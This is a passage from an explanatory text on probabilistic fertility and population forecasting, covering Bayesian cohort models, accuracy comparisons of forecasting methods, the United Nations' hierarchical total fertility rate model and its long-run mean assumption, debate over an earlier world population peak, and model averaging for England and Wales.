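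The posterior distribution is normal because a squared penalty has the same form as the logarithm of a normal density, and because the observed rates in national populations are precise enough for a normal approximation. A matrix formula gives the means, variances and covariances without simulation. Completed family size is the sum of a cohort's 30 rates, so it also has a normal distribution. Its standard deviation depends heavily on the covariances. If ten future rates each have a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.03 when the errors are independent, but 0.10 when they are perfectly correlated.

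The future rates are the model's unknowns, so their posterior distribution is the forecast. This distribution treats the weights and the size of past errors as exact, which leaves out one source of parameter uncertainty. A normal distribution also allows negative rates, but this hardly mattered in practice because only seven of the 42,000 estimated rates had a negative mean.

In the Czech forecast, the penalties conflict. If recent trends had continued, the cohort born in 1995 would have had a rate at age 25 below the 1st percentile of recorded rates for that age, and a rate at 30 near the 90th. Neither rate is penalised on its own, but hardly any cohort has had such a combination. In the central forecast, the rate at 25 is fairly stable, the recent rise at 30 reverses, and the rate at 35 rises more slowly.

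### Forecasts made in 2010

Here are the results for four countries, as children per woman. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Country | Women born in 1960 | Change from 1960 to 1970 cohort | Change from 1970 to 1980 cohort | Change from 1980 to 1990 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.01 | +0.12 ± 0.02 | +0.27 ± 0.12 | −0.01 ± 0.35 |
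| Netherlands | 1.86 | −0.10 ± 0.02 | +0.31 ± 0.08 | +0.06 ± 0.30 |
| Czech Republic | 2.03 | −0.14 ± 0.02 | −0.06 ± 0.08 | −0.05 ± 0.30 |
| Singapore | 1.88 | −0.29 ± 0.02 | −0.15 ± 0.08 | −0.17 ± 0.30 |

Summing the forecast changes between cohorts, women born in 1980 would have 2.40 children in the United States, 2.07 in the Netherlands, 1.83 in the Czech Republic and 1.44 in Singapore. The forecast intervals widen quickly for younger cohorts, because women born in 1970 were already 40 in 2010 and had almost finished having children, while those born in 1990 were only 20. The change between the 1980 and 1990 cohorts was not distinguishable from zero at the 90 per cent level in any country.

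The American data ended in 2007, just before the long fall in births among young women, so the figure of 2.40 is very likely too high. The interval does not account for that fall, because nothing in the historical data resembled it.

Schmertmann and colleagues tested the model by pretending that it was 1985 and forecasting the completed family sizes of cohorts in 15 countries. The results by age were:

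| Age in 1985 | Average error (children) | Inside 90% interval | Inside 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 85% | 54% |
| 25 | 0.09 | 81% | 31% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 94% | 38% |
| 35 | 0.01 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 0.00 | 100% | 88% |

Over all ages, the 90 per cent intervals contained 92 per cent of outcomes, but this figure partly averages intervals that were too narrow for women of 25 with intervals that were too wide for women over 35, for whom the errors were tiny. The worst forecast was for Portuguese women born in 1965. Their 90 per cent interval ran from 1.11 to 1.71 children, but they had 1.83, because the model had extended a decline that then slowed. Each age has only about fifteen outcomes, and the test used a prior based partly on the same cohorts because older data were lacking. Schmertmann and colleagues found that the prior barely changed when they built it from other countries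 and periods, so the overlap probably did little harm.

Without the age patterns, the time penalties alone reduced the coverage of the 90 per cent intervals from 92 to 73 per cent. Separate time-series models for each age reached 77 per cent, and 84 per cent of the actual family sizes were above these models' median forecasts. Separate models ignore that forecast errors at neighbouring ages tend to be in the same direction, so their intervals for the sum of the rates are too narrow.

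### Twenty methods compared

The 1985 test included only two competing methods, both weak. Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä ran a much larger comparison in *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility* (2018). They collected 20 methods in 162 variants and tested the best variant of each on 1,096 cohorts from 29 countries in the Human Fertility Database. For each cohort, they hid the rates above some age between 20 and 39, completed the record up to age 40, and compared the result with the actual figure. This gave 8,652 forecast errors.

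Only four methods consistently had smaller errors than the freeze-rate forecast. Two were simple: the five-year extrapolation, and a time-series model that de Beer published in the 1980s. The other two were Bayesian: the model by Schmertmann and colleagues, and a method that spreads the United Nations' forecasts of the TFR over the ages of mothers. Their errors, as a percentage of the actual family size, were:

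| Method | Half of errors below | 90% of errors below | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year extrapolation | 0.8 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| De Beer | 1.0 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| United Nations, spread over ages | 1.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Freeze rates | 1.6 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

The rows are ordered by how many other methods each method beat, and a different measure would change the order. The method based on the United Nations' forecasts has the lowest average error, about 0.05 children for a family size of two, compared with about 0.07 for the freeze-rate forecast. The simple extrapolations were up to 40 per cent more accurate than frozen rates for women over 30, but no more accurate, and often less accurate, for women under 25. The method based on the United Nations' forecasts did best for the youngest women and lost its lead after 35.

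Only eight of the 20 methods provided intervals. Six of these clearly understated the uncertainty, and one had intervals that were much too wide. The model by Schmertmann and colleagues was the only one with roughly the right coverage.

Bohk-Ewald and colleagues concluded that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones, and that anyone proposing a new method should first show that it beats frozen rates and the two simple extrapolations. The evidence is strong, because they repeated the exercise with United Nations data for 201 countries and found much the same picture in every region. Myrskylä, a coauthor, helped to develop the two top-ranked methods, but the code is public and the main finding does not depend on which of the four comes first.

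The seven methods that only fit a curve to a cohort's births so far took the bottom seven places in the comparison, including those designed for curves with a hump. They don't use trends over time or data from other countries, and with few births on record, many different curves fit about equally well. Extrapolations that modelled age, calendar year and cohort together did worse than simpler ones, perhaps because they fitted past fluctuations too closely. The two successful Bayesian methods are also complex, but they add information from other countries.

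The result has two limitations. Many of the test countries had long, steady trends towards later childbearing, which favours frozen rates for forecasting a cohort's total. Every test cohort was also at least 20 years old, so the comparison does not apply to long-range forecasts, in which most births will be to women who are now children or not yet born. None of the methods could handle a sudden break, such as the collapse of East German fertility after reunification or Algeria's fall from over eight children per woman to two between the 1970s and the 2000s.

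### What a point forecast leaves out

Ellison, Dodd and Forster, in *Forecasting of cohort fertility under a hierarchical Bayesian approach*, answered that a forecast has limited use without a reliable measure of its uncertainty, and that complex models are worth the effort because they can provide one. The ranking above depends only on the central forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both predict 1.80 children, one with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other with 0.10, and the cohort ends up with 1.90. Both have an error of 0.10, even though the first gave that outcome almost no probability.

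Scoring rules distinguish the overconfident forecaster from the cautious one. The continuous ranked probability score measures the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Lower is better. The overconfident forecaster scores 0.089 and the cautious one 0.060. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome, penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. On this score, the overconfident forecaster gets 9.5 and the cautious one −0.9.

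Ellison and colleagues also built a model of their own. It keeps the three basic curves from past cohorts but drops the fixed penalties. The logarithm of each rate equals a mixture of the basic curves plus a deviation, so no rate can be negative. If d is the previous cohort's deviation at the same age and s is the slope over the last five cohorts, then:

expected deviation = a × d + b × (d + s)

The freeze-rate rule has weight a and the freeze-slope rule has weight b. With a = 0.3, b = 0.6, d = 0.10 and s = 0.02, the next cohort's expected deviation is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.102. The model is hierarchical because all ages and cohorts share these weights and the size of the random errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimates these shared parameters for each country jointly with the rest of the model, so the intervals include the uncertainty about them. In every country b was larger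 than a and their sum was below 1, so trends continue for a while and then fade.

They tested the model on 29 countries with data up to 2004:

| Measure | Hierarchical model | Schmertmann and colleagues | Five-year extrapolation | Freeze rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (children) | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Coverage of 90% interval | 76% | 83% | 56% | none |
| Coverage of 50% interval | 58% | 54% | 32% | none |

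The five-year extrapolation had the smallest errors, but its 90 per cent intervals missed almost half of the outcomes, and some of its logarithmic scores were too poor to fit on the chart. This partly supports the reply to Bohk-Ewald and colleagues, but the extrapolation still beat both Bayesian models on the continuous ranked probability score. Most of the women in the test were at least 32 in 2004, so little remained to forecast and the errors were around one child per hundred women. A forecaster could put wider intervals around the simple method, for example by basing them on its past errors. The results therefore support using calibrated intervals, and a complex model is one way to produce them.

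The hierarchical model did worst in post-communist countries, where its 90 per cent intervals covered 71 per cent of outcomes, compared with 96 per cent for the older model. After the sharp falls of the 1990s the estimated weights were low, so the forecasts for Russia, for example, quickly returned to a fixed curve while the actual rates at older ages kept rising. In the other countries the hierarchical model had slightly better coverage than the older one, 79 against 77 per cent. Estimating the weights from the data works well unless the recent data contain a break, in which case weights fixed by a long history are safer.

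### Women by number of earlier children

Family size can fall by the same amount in two countries for different reasons. In Japan, fewer women became mothers and fewer mothers had a second child, while in Ireland the largest falls were in third and later births. The model by Ellison and colleagues is parity-specific, meaning it forecasts separate rates for women with no children, one, two, and three or more.

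Such rates need a different denominator, the person-years of women at risk of that particular birth. Few countries publish this every year, so the model reconstructs it. It starts with a cohort of women who are all childless at 15 and moves them to the next family size as births occur. If 1,000 childless women have 20 first births in a year, 980 are still childless at the end of it and 20 have one child. The method ignores any link between family size and death or migration.

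Ellison and colleagues modelled the rates at each parity as a smooth surface over age and cohort. They added priors that make completed family size, and the shares of women who go on to another child, change slowly between cohorts. They took the typical size of these changes from past data, which for completed family size is about 0.05 children from one cohort to the next.

They fitted the model to 16 countries with data ending in 2000, 2005, 2010 or 2015, as far as each country's records allowed, and compared the forecasts with what happened later. They also ran a version without parity, which isolates the effect of the extra information. For completed family size the results were:

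| Method | Average error (children) | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 50% interval | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity-specific model | 0.012 | 87% | 61% | 0.013 |
| Same model without parity | 0.013 | 94% | 67% | 0.015 |
| United Nations, spread over ages | 0.019 | 70% | 36% | 0.022 |
| Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.026 | 71% | 51% | 0.022 |
| Five-year extrapolation | 0.015 | none used | none used | 0.015 |
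| Freeze rates | 0.028 | none | none | 0.028 |

Parity information improved the forecasts only slightly. The version without parity already performed much better than the older Bayesian models, so most of the gain seems to come from the smooth surfaces and the slow-change priors. The method based on the United Nations' forecasts was at some disadvantage because its calendar-year rates had to be approximately converted to cohort rates. The five-year extrapolation, judged only on its point forecasts, did as well as the version without parity and often better than the parity-specific model in individual countries.

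Coverage was worse for individual ages than for completed family size. The 90 per cent intervals of the parity-specific model contained only 60 per cent of the actual age-specific rates, and none of the other models exceeded 71 per cent. Errors at different ages partly cancel in the total, so a model can have good intervals for completed family size and poor ones for the rate at a single age, such as 32. Coverage for completed family size is therefore not a reliable guide for users who need births by mother's age.

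Forecasts made in 2000 for younger cohorts of Czech women differed widely. The parity-specific model and its simpler version predicted that completed family size would recover to about replacement level, while the other methods predicted a steep fall to unprecedented lows. It actually declined gradually, between the two predictions but much closer to the first. For the United States, the five-year extrapolation was the most accurate forecast from 2000. The model by Schmertmann and colleagues overstated the recovery in its forecasts from both 2000 and 2005.

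The parity-specific model needs long and reliable series of births by birth order. Many countries in the Human Fertility Database lack them, and the database covers mostly rich countries with good registration.

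## United Nations fertility projections for every country

The United Nations publishes projections for every country, so it needs a model that works without series of births by cohort or birth order. According to Liu and Raftery's *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, only about 80 of roughly 200 countries have long-established and accurate birth registration. For the rest, demographers estimate the TFR from surveys and censuses, traditionally as five-year averages since 1950. Alkema, Raftery, Gerland and colleagues published a model for such data in 2011. It forecasts only the TFR, and a later step converts each forecast into birth rates by mother's age.

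In the older method, an analyst used judgement to choose one of three ready-made patterns of fertility decline for each country. The projected decline stopped when the TFR reached 1.85. If a country's TFR was already below 1.85, the projection rose by 0.05 children per woman every five years until it reached that level.

### The decline and what follows it

Fertility has fallen in much the same way in most countries. Before the decline it is high and fairly stable. Then it falls, slowly at first, fastest about halfway down, and slowly again as it passes below the replacement level. Afterwards it fluctuates at a low level, and in several countries it has risen a little. Every country has begun its decline, so a forecast only needs to describe the decline and the phase after it.

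During the decline, the model calculates the next five-year period's TFR from the current one, f:

f(next) = f − g(f) + shock

The expected fall, g, depends on how high fertility is. Raftery and colleagues write it as the difference between two S-shaped curves, which gives it the name double-logistic function. In a slightly rearranged form it is:

g(f) = d × [S(f; m₁, w₁) − S(f; m₂, w₂)]

S(f; m, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.39 × (f − m) / w))

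Each S climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over a range of width w centred on m. The curve with m₁ lies at low fertility and determines how the decline slows down. The curve with m₂ lies at high fertility and determines how the decline gets going. The largest possible fall in five years is d. Take an invented country with d = 0.6, m₁ = 2.5, w₁ = 2, m₂ = 5.75 and w₂ = 1.5:

| Current TFR | Expected fall in the next five years |
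|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.06 |
| 6.0 | 0.19 |
| 5.0 | 0.54 |
| 4.0 | 0.58 |
| 3.0 | 0.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 |

The typical size of the shocks also depends on the level of fertility, and it is larger for the years before 1975.

The decline phase ends once the TFR has risen in two consecutive five-year periods while below 2. By 2010, 21 countries met this condition: 19 in Europe, the United States and Singapore. From then on the TFR follows a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before it:

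f(next) = μ + ρ × (f − μ) + shock

Here μ (mu) is the long-run mean and ρ (rho) is the share of the current distance from μ that remains after five years. If ρ is 0.89, the distance shrinks by 11 per cent every five years and halves in about thirty years.

### A dozen data points per country

The double-logistic curve has five parameters, and most countries have at most twelve five-year periods of data for estimating them, with many having fewer relevant ones. By the model's definition, Nigeria's decline began in 1980, and by 2015 its TFR was still about 5.7. Nigeria's data therefore contain no information about the end of its decline, where m₁ and w₁ apply.

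Alkema and colleagues solved this with a hierarchical model. They assume that each country's five parameters come from a shared "world distribution" and estimate that distribution together with the parameters, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Suppose one country's own data give an estimated maximum fall of 1.2 children per five years, with a standard error of 0.4, and the maximum falls across the world average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate of 0.72, close to the world average. If the country's data were better, with a standard error of 0.1, the estimate would be 1.08.

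The forecast for a country early in its fertility decline depends heavily on how other countries' declines went. The model treats countries as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the forecaster has no reason to expect one country to differ from another in any particular direction. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it makes forecasts for African countries rest largely on Asian, European and Latin American history.

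Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, adapted the model to single years because the United Nations wanted annual figures. They found that in some major countries the annual departures from the expected fall had a correlation of about 0.7 from one year to the next. Over a long period, departures with that correlation add up to a standard deviation about 2.4 times as large as independent departures of the same size, so a model that treated them as independent would give intervals that are much too narrow. Liu and colleagues therefore let part of each year's departure carry over into the next.

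### The assumed long-run mean

In the early version of the model, every country that had finished its fertility decline had the same long-run mean of 2.1, roughly the replacement level. Alkema and colleagues chose this value, but they estimated ρ and the standard deviation of the shocks from the 54 five-year periods that the 21 countries had spent in this phase. The estimates were 0.89 and 0.10, and the forecasts treated both as exact.

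The forecast for any horizon follows from a short formula. After h five-year periods, starting from f₀, the median and the variance are:

median = μ + ρʰ × (f₀ − μ)

variance = σ² × (1 − ρ²ʰ) / (1 − ρ²)

For a country with a TFR of 1.3, a forecast 50 years ahead covers ten periods. Since 0.89¹⁰ is 0.312, the median is 2.1 − 0.312 × 0.8 = 1.85. The variance is 0.01 × 0.903 / 0.208 = 0.0434, so the standard deviation is 0.21 and the 80 per cent interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.1. Under the old rule of 0.05 children per period, the same country would have reached 1.80. The new central forecast was therefore close to the old one, but the new method also gave an interval around it.

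Replacing 2.1 with 1.6 and changing nothing else gives the right-hand columns of this table:

| Years ahead | Median, long-run mean 2.1 | 80% interval | Median, long-run mean 1.6 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.42–1.89 | 1.43 | 1.20–1.67 |
| 50 | 1.85 | 1.58–2.12 | 1.51 | 1.24–1.77 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 1.74–2.30 | 1.57 | 1.29–1.85 |

At 50 years, the median under one assumption lies outside the 80 per cent interval under the other. Both intervals have the same width because the variance does not depend on the long-run mean. A user who sees only the left-hand interval cannot tell that another defensible assumption would shift the whole interval.

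The effect on population is much larger. With a TFR of 1.85, each generation is about 12 per cent smaller than the one before it, and with 1.51 it is about 28 per cent smaller. After three generations, the first population is 68 per cent of its original size and the second is 37 per cent.

A fixed long-run mean also limits the uncertainty, so the standard deviation never exceeds 0.22, however far ahead the forecast goes. With a long-run mean of 2.1, the chance that a country's TFR is below 1.5 in the distant future is therefore about 0.3 per cent, whatever its TFR today. With a mean of 1.6, the chance is 32 per cent. Keilman and Pham's Norwegian intervals, which reached 6.1 children, were too wide rather than too narrow.

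There were too few data to estimate μ accurately for each country separately. Rearranging the autoregressive equation gives an estimate of μ from one observed five-year step, with a standard error of σ / (1 − ρ), or 0.10 / 0.11 = 0.91 children. The 21 countries had fewer than three such steps each on average, and even three steps reduce the standard error only to 0.52, which is too large to tell 1.6 from 2.1. Combining all 54 steps reduces it to 0.12, but only if every country has the same μ, which was in dispute.

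In 2012, Basten, Coleman and Gu disputed the United Nations' assumption that fertility would recover in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. They pointed out that the national statistical agencies there projected lower fertility than the United Nations did, that experts in a survey expected a smaller recovery, and that evidence on how many children people intended to have did not suggest one. They argued that the assumption came from European experience and that nothing showed it would apply in East Asia.

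Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they changed the model to accommodate it. In the revised version, each country has its own μ and ρ, drawn from a world distribution. They capped the average of the country means at 2.1 because all the critics considered 2.1 too high. The posterior distribution practically ruled out an average below 1.6. The forecasts hardly changed for most of the 21 countries, including the Netherlands. Singapore was the exception, with a long-run mean of 1.5 instead of 2.1. The software has offered country-specific means since 2013.

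Forecasters of American fertility had faced the same difficulty earlier. Lee, in a 1993 model of the US rate, set the long-run level in advance, and Tuljapurkar and Boe later gave that level a prior distribution of its own. The effect of such a prior is easy to calculate, because an uncertain μ adds a second term to the forecast variance:

variance = σ² × (1 − ρ²ʰ) / (1 − ρ²) + (1 − ρʰ)² × variance of μ

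Suppose the prior for μ is centred on 1.85 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the country at 1.3, the median after 50 years is 1.68 and the 80 per cent interval runs from 1.36 to 2.00, about a fifth wider than with μ fixed at 1.85. After 100 years, the interval is 30 per cent wider than with μ fixed. The variance added by an uncertain long-run mean levels off as the horizon grows, whereas an uncertain drift adds variance without limit. The forecast still depends on the centre of the prior, which the forecaster has to choose.

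The country-specific version still has one weakness. A country enters the post-decline phase only after its fertility has risen twice in a row, so the data for this phase come only from countries where fertility recovered. By 2010, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong had not had a recovery, so their future long-run means came from a world distribution based on 19 European countries, the United States and Singapore.

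Singapore's fertility has since fallen well below what the model would have forecast. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) gives its TFR as 1.24 a decade ago, 0.97 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. Two five-year steps from 1.24, using the published values and a long-run mean of 2.1, give a median of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The 2025 figure is four standard deviations below that median. With a long-run mean of 1.5, the median is 1.29, and the 2025 figure is still three standard deviations below it. Single years vary more than five-year averages, and Singapore is an extreme case, but the 2024 figure is also more than two standard deviations below the lower median. A lower long-run mean would therefore not have been enough to correct the forecast, and the model also did not allow for a low rate that kept falling.

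### Turning paths of fertility into populations

To project populations, Raftery and colleagues combined each simulated path of a country's TFR with a joint path of female and male life expectancy from a similar hierarchical model. Established United Nations methods convert each TFR into fertility rates by age of mother, and the cohort-component method then projects the population by age and sex. Because each trajectory describes a complete population, forecasters can calculate the distribution of any quantity that depends on age. Egypt, for example, had 10.7 people aged 20–64 for each person aged 65 or over, and the median forecast for 2100 is 1.4, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.0 to 2.0.

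These early projections left out several sources of uncertainty. They used the United Nations' single assumed path for future migration and treated the starting population as exact. The conversion to age-specific rates accounts for uncertainty about the number of births but not about their timing, which Liu and Raftery consider much less important.

For regions and for the world, forecasters also need to know whether countries' errors go in the same direction. Suppose ten countries each have a forecast with a standard deviation of 10 million people. The standard deviation of the total is 32 million if the errors are independent, and 61 million if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. The shared world distribution creates some correlation between countries, but Raftery and colleagues thought that fertility was probably more correlated than this, for instance between neighbours. Fosdick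 and Raftery modelled the additional correlation in 2014.

The developers tested the whole method by fitting the model to data for 1950–1990 and projecting the populations of 159 countries to 2010. They judged the projections of population, fertility and life expectancy reasonably accurate and the intervals reasonably well calibrated. This is good evidence for projections about twenty years ahead, but weaker evidence for projections to 2100, because everyone over 20 in 2010 was already alive in 1990. The test also could not reveal a wrong long-run mean, because after twenty years a mean of 1.6 instead of 2.1 lowers the median TFR by only 0.19, less than the distance from the median to either limit of the 80 per cent interval.

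The choice of countries also made the test easier. The test covered 159 countries with just under 90 per cent of the world's people, but left out 38 countries with generalised HIV epidemics, whose death rates needed a different model. A forecaster in 1990 could not have said with any confidence which countries to leave out.

### Errors in the past data

The original model treated past TFRs as exact, but they are far from exact for a country like Nigeria. Liu and Raftery used 128 estimates of Nigerian fertility from censuses and several kinds of survey. These estimates often differ by more than one child per woman for the same year.

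They added a layer to the hierarchical model for such data. Each published estimate equals the unobserved true TFR plus a bias and a random error that depend on the source and estimation method. To measure the bias, they compared each type of source with the United Nations' own estimates of past fertility. For Nigeria, the best source was direct estimates from the Demographic and Health Surveys, an international programme of household interviews. These were too high by 0.11 children on average, with a random error of 0.38. Indirect estimates from another international survey had a random error of 1.35.

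Suppose that, for the same year, the Demographic and Health Survey gives a TFR of 5.9, and a malaria survey, with a bias of 0.22 and a random error of 0.56, gives 6.3. Subtracting each survey's bias leaves 5.79 and 6.08. Weighting these by the inverse of their variances gives a corrected estimate of 5.88, with a standard error of 0.31. The full model also takes account of the years before and after, since the TFR rarely jumps.

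Every simulated future then starts from its own simulated past. In one trajectory Nigeria's current TFR might be 5.5, and in another 6.0. The trajectories can even differ on whether a country has finished its decline. To test the extension, Liu and Raftery fitted both versions to data up to 2005 and forecast the two following five-year periods for 201 countries:

| Version of the model | Average error (children) | Outcomes inside 80% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
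|---|---|---|---|
| Past TFRs taken as exact | 0.250 | 74.0% | 86.7% |
| Past TFRs uncertain | 0.242 | 79.6% | 94.5% |

The central forecasts barely improved, but the share of outcomes outside the 95 per cent interval fell from 13 per cent to about 5. The intervals widened noticeably for countries that depend on surveys, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and changed little for Europe and North America. Since African countries also have the highest fertility, their share of the uncertainty about world population grows. Projections that treated estimates of the past as exact already had an 80 per cent interval of 3.4 to 4.8 billion for sub-Saharan Africa's population in 2100.

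The correction depends on the assumption that the United Nations' estimates are right on average, even if any single one may be wrong. If the analysts have systematically overestimated or underestimated fertility in a region, the comparison cannot detect it. In China, for example, many families did not report births under the one-child policy, and several years later primary schools enrolled many more children than the birth records implied. Liu and Raftery left China out of their analysis for this reason. They also ran a simulation with invented Nigerian data, in which the 80 per cent intervals contained the true past TFR 86 per cent of the time. Because the data came from the model itself, the simulation confirms that the calculation works but does not test the assumption.

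### Official adoption

The United Nations adopted the method in stages. The 2010 edition of *World Population Prospects* used the model's median TFR as its main projection, still as a single path. Projected fertility in Africa fell more slowly than in earlier editions, and projected fertility in Europe rose slowly towards replacement instead of stopping at 1.85. The United Nations put experimental probabilistic projections online in November 2012 and released a full set in 2014. The method became part of the regular edition in 2015, which Liu and Raftery give as the date of official adoption.

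Statistics New Zealand made its official national projections probabilistic slightly earlier, in 2012. Its demographers set the middle path for fertility, mortality and migration by judgement and simulate random departures around it. This method is simpler than a hierarchical model and suits an agency that covers one country with good registration data, but the long-run level again depends on judgement.

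The median projection for world population in 2100 fell from 11.2 billion in the 2017 edition, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.5 to 13.2 billion, to 10.2 billion in the 2024 edition. The new median is inside the old interval, but it moved by about one standard deviation in seven years, with more than seventy-five years still to go. If the 2017 distribution had been right, most of the uncertainty should have been resolved much later. Changes in data and method explain part of the revision, but its size suggests that the 2017 interval was too narrow.

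### Low fertility and the date of the peak

New editions normally appear every two years, but the 2024 edition was still the latest in late October 2026, when the UN Population Division's home page presented it as the flagship report. In its announcement of that edition, the United Nations (2024) expected world population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

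In *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, thirty years earlier than in the main United Nations projection. They argue that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, which in the United Nations projection happens about two decades from now. Part of the difference is the definition of replacement. They put the level for the whole world nearer 2.20 births per woman than 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. World fertility is now about that level, so small errors in measuring it move the estimated date of the crossing by years. In an interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde dated the crossing to 2023.

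Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's main evidence is a statistical model of 236 countries since 1950. It separates the changes in fertility that countries have in common from each country's own trend. The common part peaked in 1978. The country-specific trend is downward in 219 countries and is not flattening out in any. Fertility is falling fastest among women with little money or schooling, and in countries with low or middle incomes. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations, such as income, housing costs or women's education, fits this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

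The United Nations' model also projects that fertility will fall in every country that is still above replacement, so a downward trend does not by itself contradict it. In the model, each country's decline slows and stops, and its fertility then fluctuates around a long-run mean. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find no country where the decline has stopped. This weakens the case for a long-run mean near 2, though fertility cannot fall forever and may still level off.

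Recent birth counts are more direct evidence. Aris reports from the paper that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the United Nations had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. The 2024 projections were clearly too high for these countries. The figures do not show whether they were also too high for the rest of the world, since the shortfall implies that these countries were projected to have about 18 million births, roughly one in seven of the world's 130 million or so a year.

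The United Nations' method gives practically no probability to a world population that peaks at 9 billion in 2056. On that path, the population in 2050 could not be above 9 billion. The 2022 edition gave a median of 9.7 billion for 2050, with a 95 per cent interval of 9.4 to 10.0 billion, which puts 9 billion more than four standard deviations below the median. The 2024 edition's central figure for that year is almost the same.

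At the current annual number, the world would have about 3.25 billion births between now and 2050. If births everywhere stayed 9.3 per cent below that, the population in 2050 would be about 0.3 billion smaller, at the lower limit of the interval. For the population to be 9 billion in 2050, births from now on would have to average more than a fifth below the current number. That shortfall is more than twice as large as the one in the 37 countries, and it would have to occur in all countries at once. A smaller shortfall would be enough if today's population is below the official estimate, an error that the United Nations' intervals do not account for.

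The early peak is therefore a strong forecast that goes well beyond the births counted so far. But a standard deviation of about 0.15 billion for 2050 is also hard to defend, because the shortfall already seen in 37 countries would, if it spread, move the world total from the middle of the 95 per cent interval to its lower bound. World intervals are narrow because errors in different countries partly cancel, but they stop cancelling if they share a cause, such as a long-run mean that is too high for most countries. Treating national errors as mostly independent is risky when 219 of 236 national trends point the same way.

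Some of the current fall may also be temporary, if women in middle-income countries are postponing births as Czech women did in the 1990s. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, distinguishes birth rates by cohort from rates by calendar year when it assesses whether low fertility will last. South Korea's TFR has risen for two consecutive years, though only to about 0.8. Under the rule for five-year averages, even a lasting Korean recovery would take a decade to count as the end of the decline.

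## Uncertainty about the model in forecasts of population growth

The United Nations' intervals come from one model of fertility, so they leave out the chance that the model is wrong. Forecasters can include part of this model uncertainty by running several models and giving more weight to those that account better for the data. Abel, Bijak and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating uncertainty in time series population forecasts*, did this for England and Wales with 27 models. The models forecast only the growth of the total population, without accounting for age, births or deaths.

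### Calm and turbulent years

Their data are mid-year population totals from 1841 to 2007, taken from the Human Mortality Database and including military personnel. The population grew from 15.8 to 53.9 million. Its yearly growth rate, r, was high until about 1910, low between the wars, higher in the baby boom of the 1950s and early 1960s, and low again in the late 1970s. Because r has no stable average, Abel and colleagues modelled its change from one year to the next:

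y(t) = r(t) − r(t − 1)

These changes average about zero, but their size varies widely. From 1848 to 1851 they were 0.29, −0.15, 0.61 and −0.42 percentage points. From 2002 to 2006 they were 0.00, 0.04, 0.15, 0.03 and −0.01. They varied most during the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. Baby booms also cause large changes, because births rise steeply within a few years and later fall back. A model with constant variance uses one standard deviation for all years, about 0.22 points here, which is too small for wartime and too large for the calm years after 2000.

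### The candidate models

The simplest candidate treats each change as an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the growth rate follows a random walk. Eight autoregressive models, AR(1) to AR(8), add a memory of up to eight years:

y(t) = a₁y(t − 1) + … + aₚy(t − p) + shock(t)

If a₁ is −0.2 and the growth rate rises by 0.5 points this year, an AR(1) model predicts a fall of 0.1 points next year. When the variance was assumed constant, the estimates of a₁ for recent years were negative, so jumps in growth tended to reverse in part. This makes the forecast intervals narrower than those of the random walk.

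Abel and colleagues combined each of these nine models with three assumptions about the size of the shocks, which makes 27. One is constant variance. Another is stochastic volatility, in which the variance changes every year and has its own autoregressive model. With h as the logarithm of the variance:

h(t) = m + b × (h(t − 1) − m) + disturbance(t)

standard deviation of shock(t) = exp(h(t) / 2)

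Modelling the logarithm of the variance keeps the variance positive. For the model without memory, the estimates were m = −12.28 and b = 0.92, and the disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.67. The long-run level of the yearly standard deviation is therefore exp(−12.28/2) = 0.0022, or 0.22 points. A typical disturbance multiplies or divides the year's standard deviation by 1.4, and about half of any departure of h from its average remains after eight years. A turbulent year makes the next few years more likely to be turbulent, but a forecast for 25 years ahead depends mostly on the long-run level.

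The third assumption is random variance shifts, in which the standard deviation stays the same for years, then changes by a random factor. The estimated chance of a change was about 4 per cent a year. In the fitted model, the standard deviation drops in 1858, rises sharply for the wars and the pandemic, and drops again in the early 1950s.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayes' rule works for models as it does for parameters:

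p(model | data) = p(data | model) × p(model) / p(data)

Abel and colleagues gave each of the 27 models a prior probability of 1/27 because they had no reason to prefer any of them. The factor p(data | model) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole observed series under the model, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. It equals the product of the model's one-year-ahead forecast probabilities for every year. A model therefore gains weight if it would have forecast each year well from the years before.

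The combined forecast is a mixture of the models' predictive distributions, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

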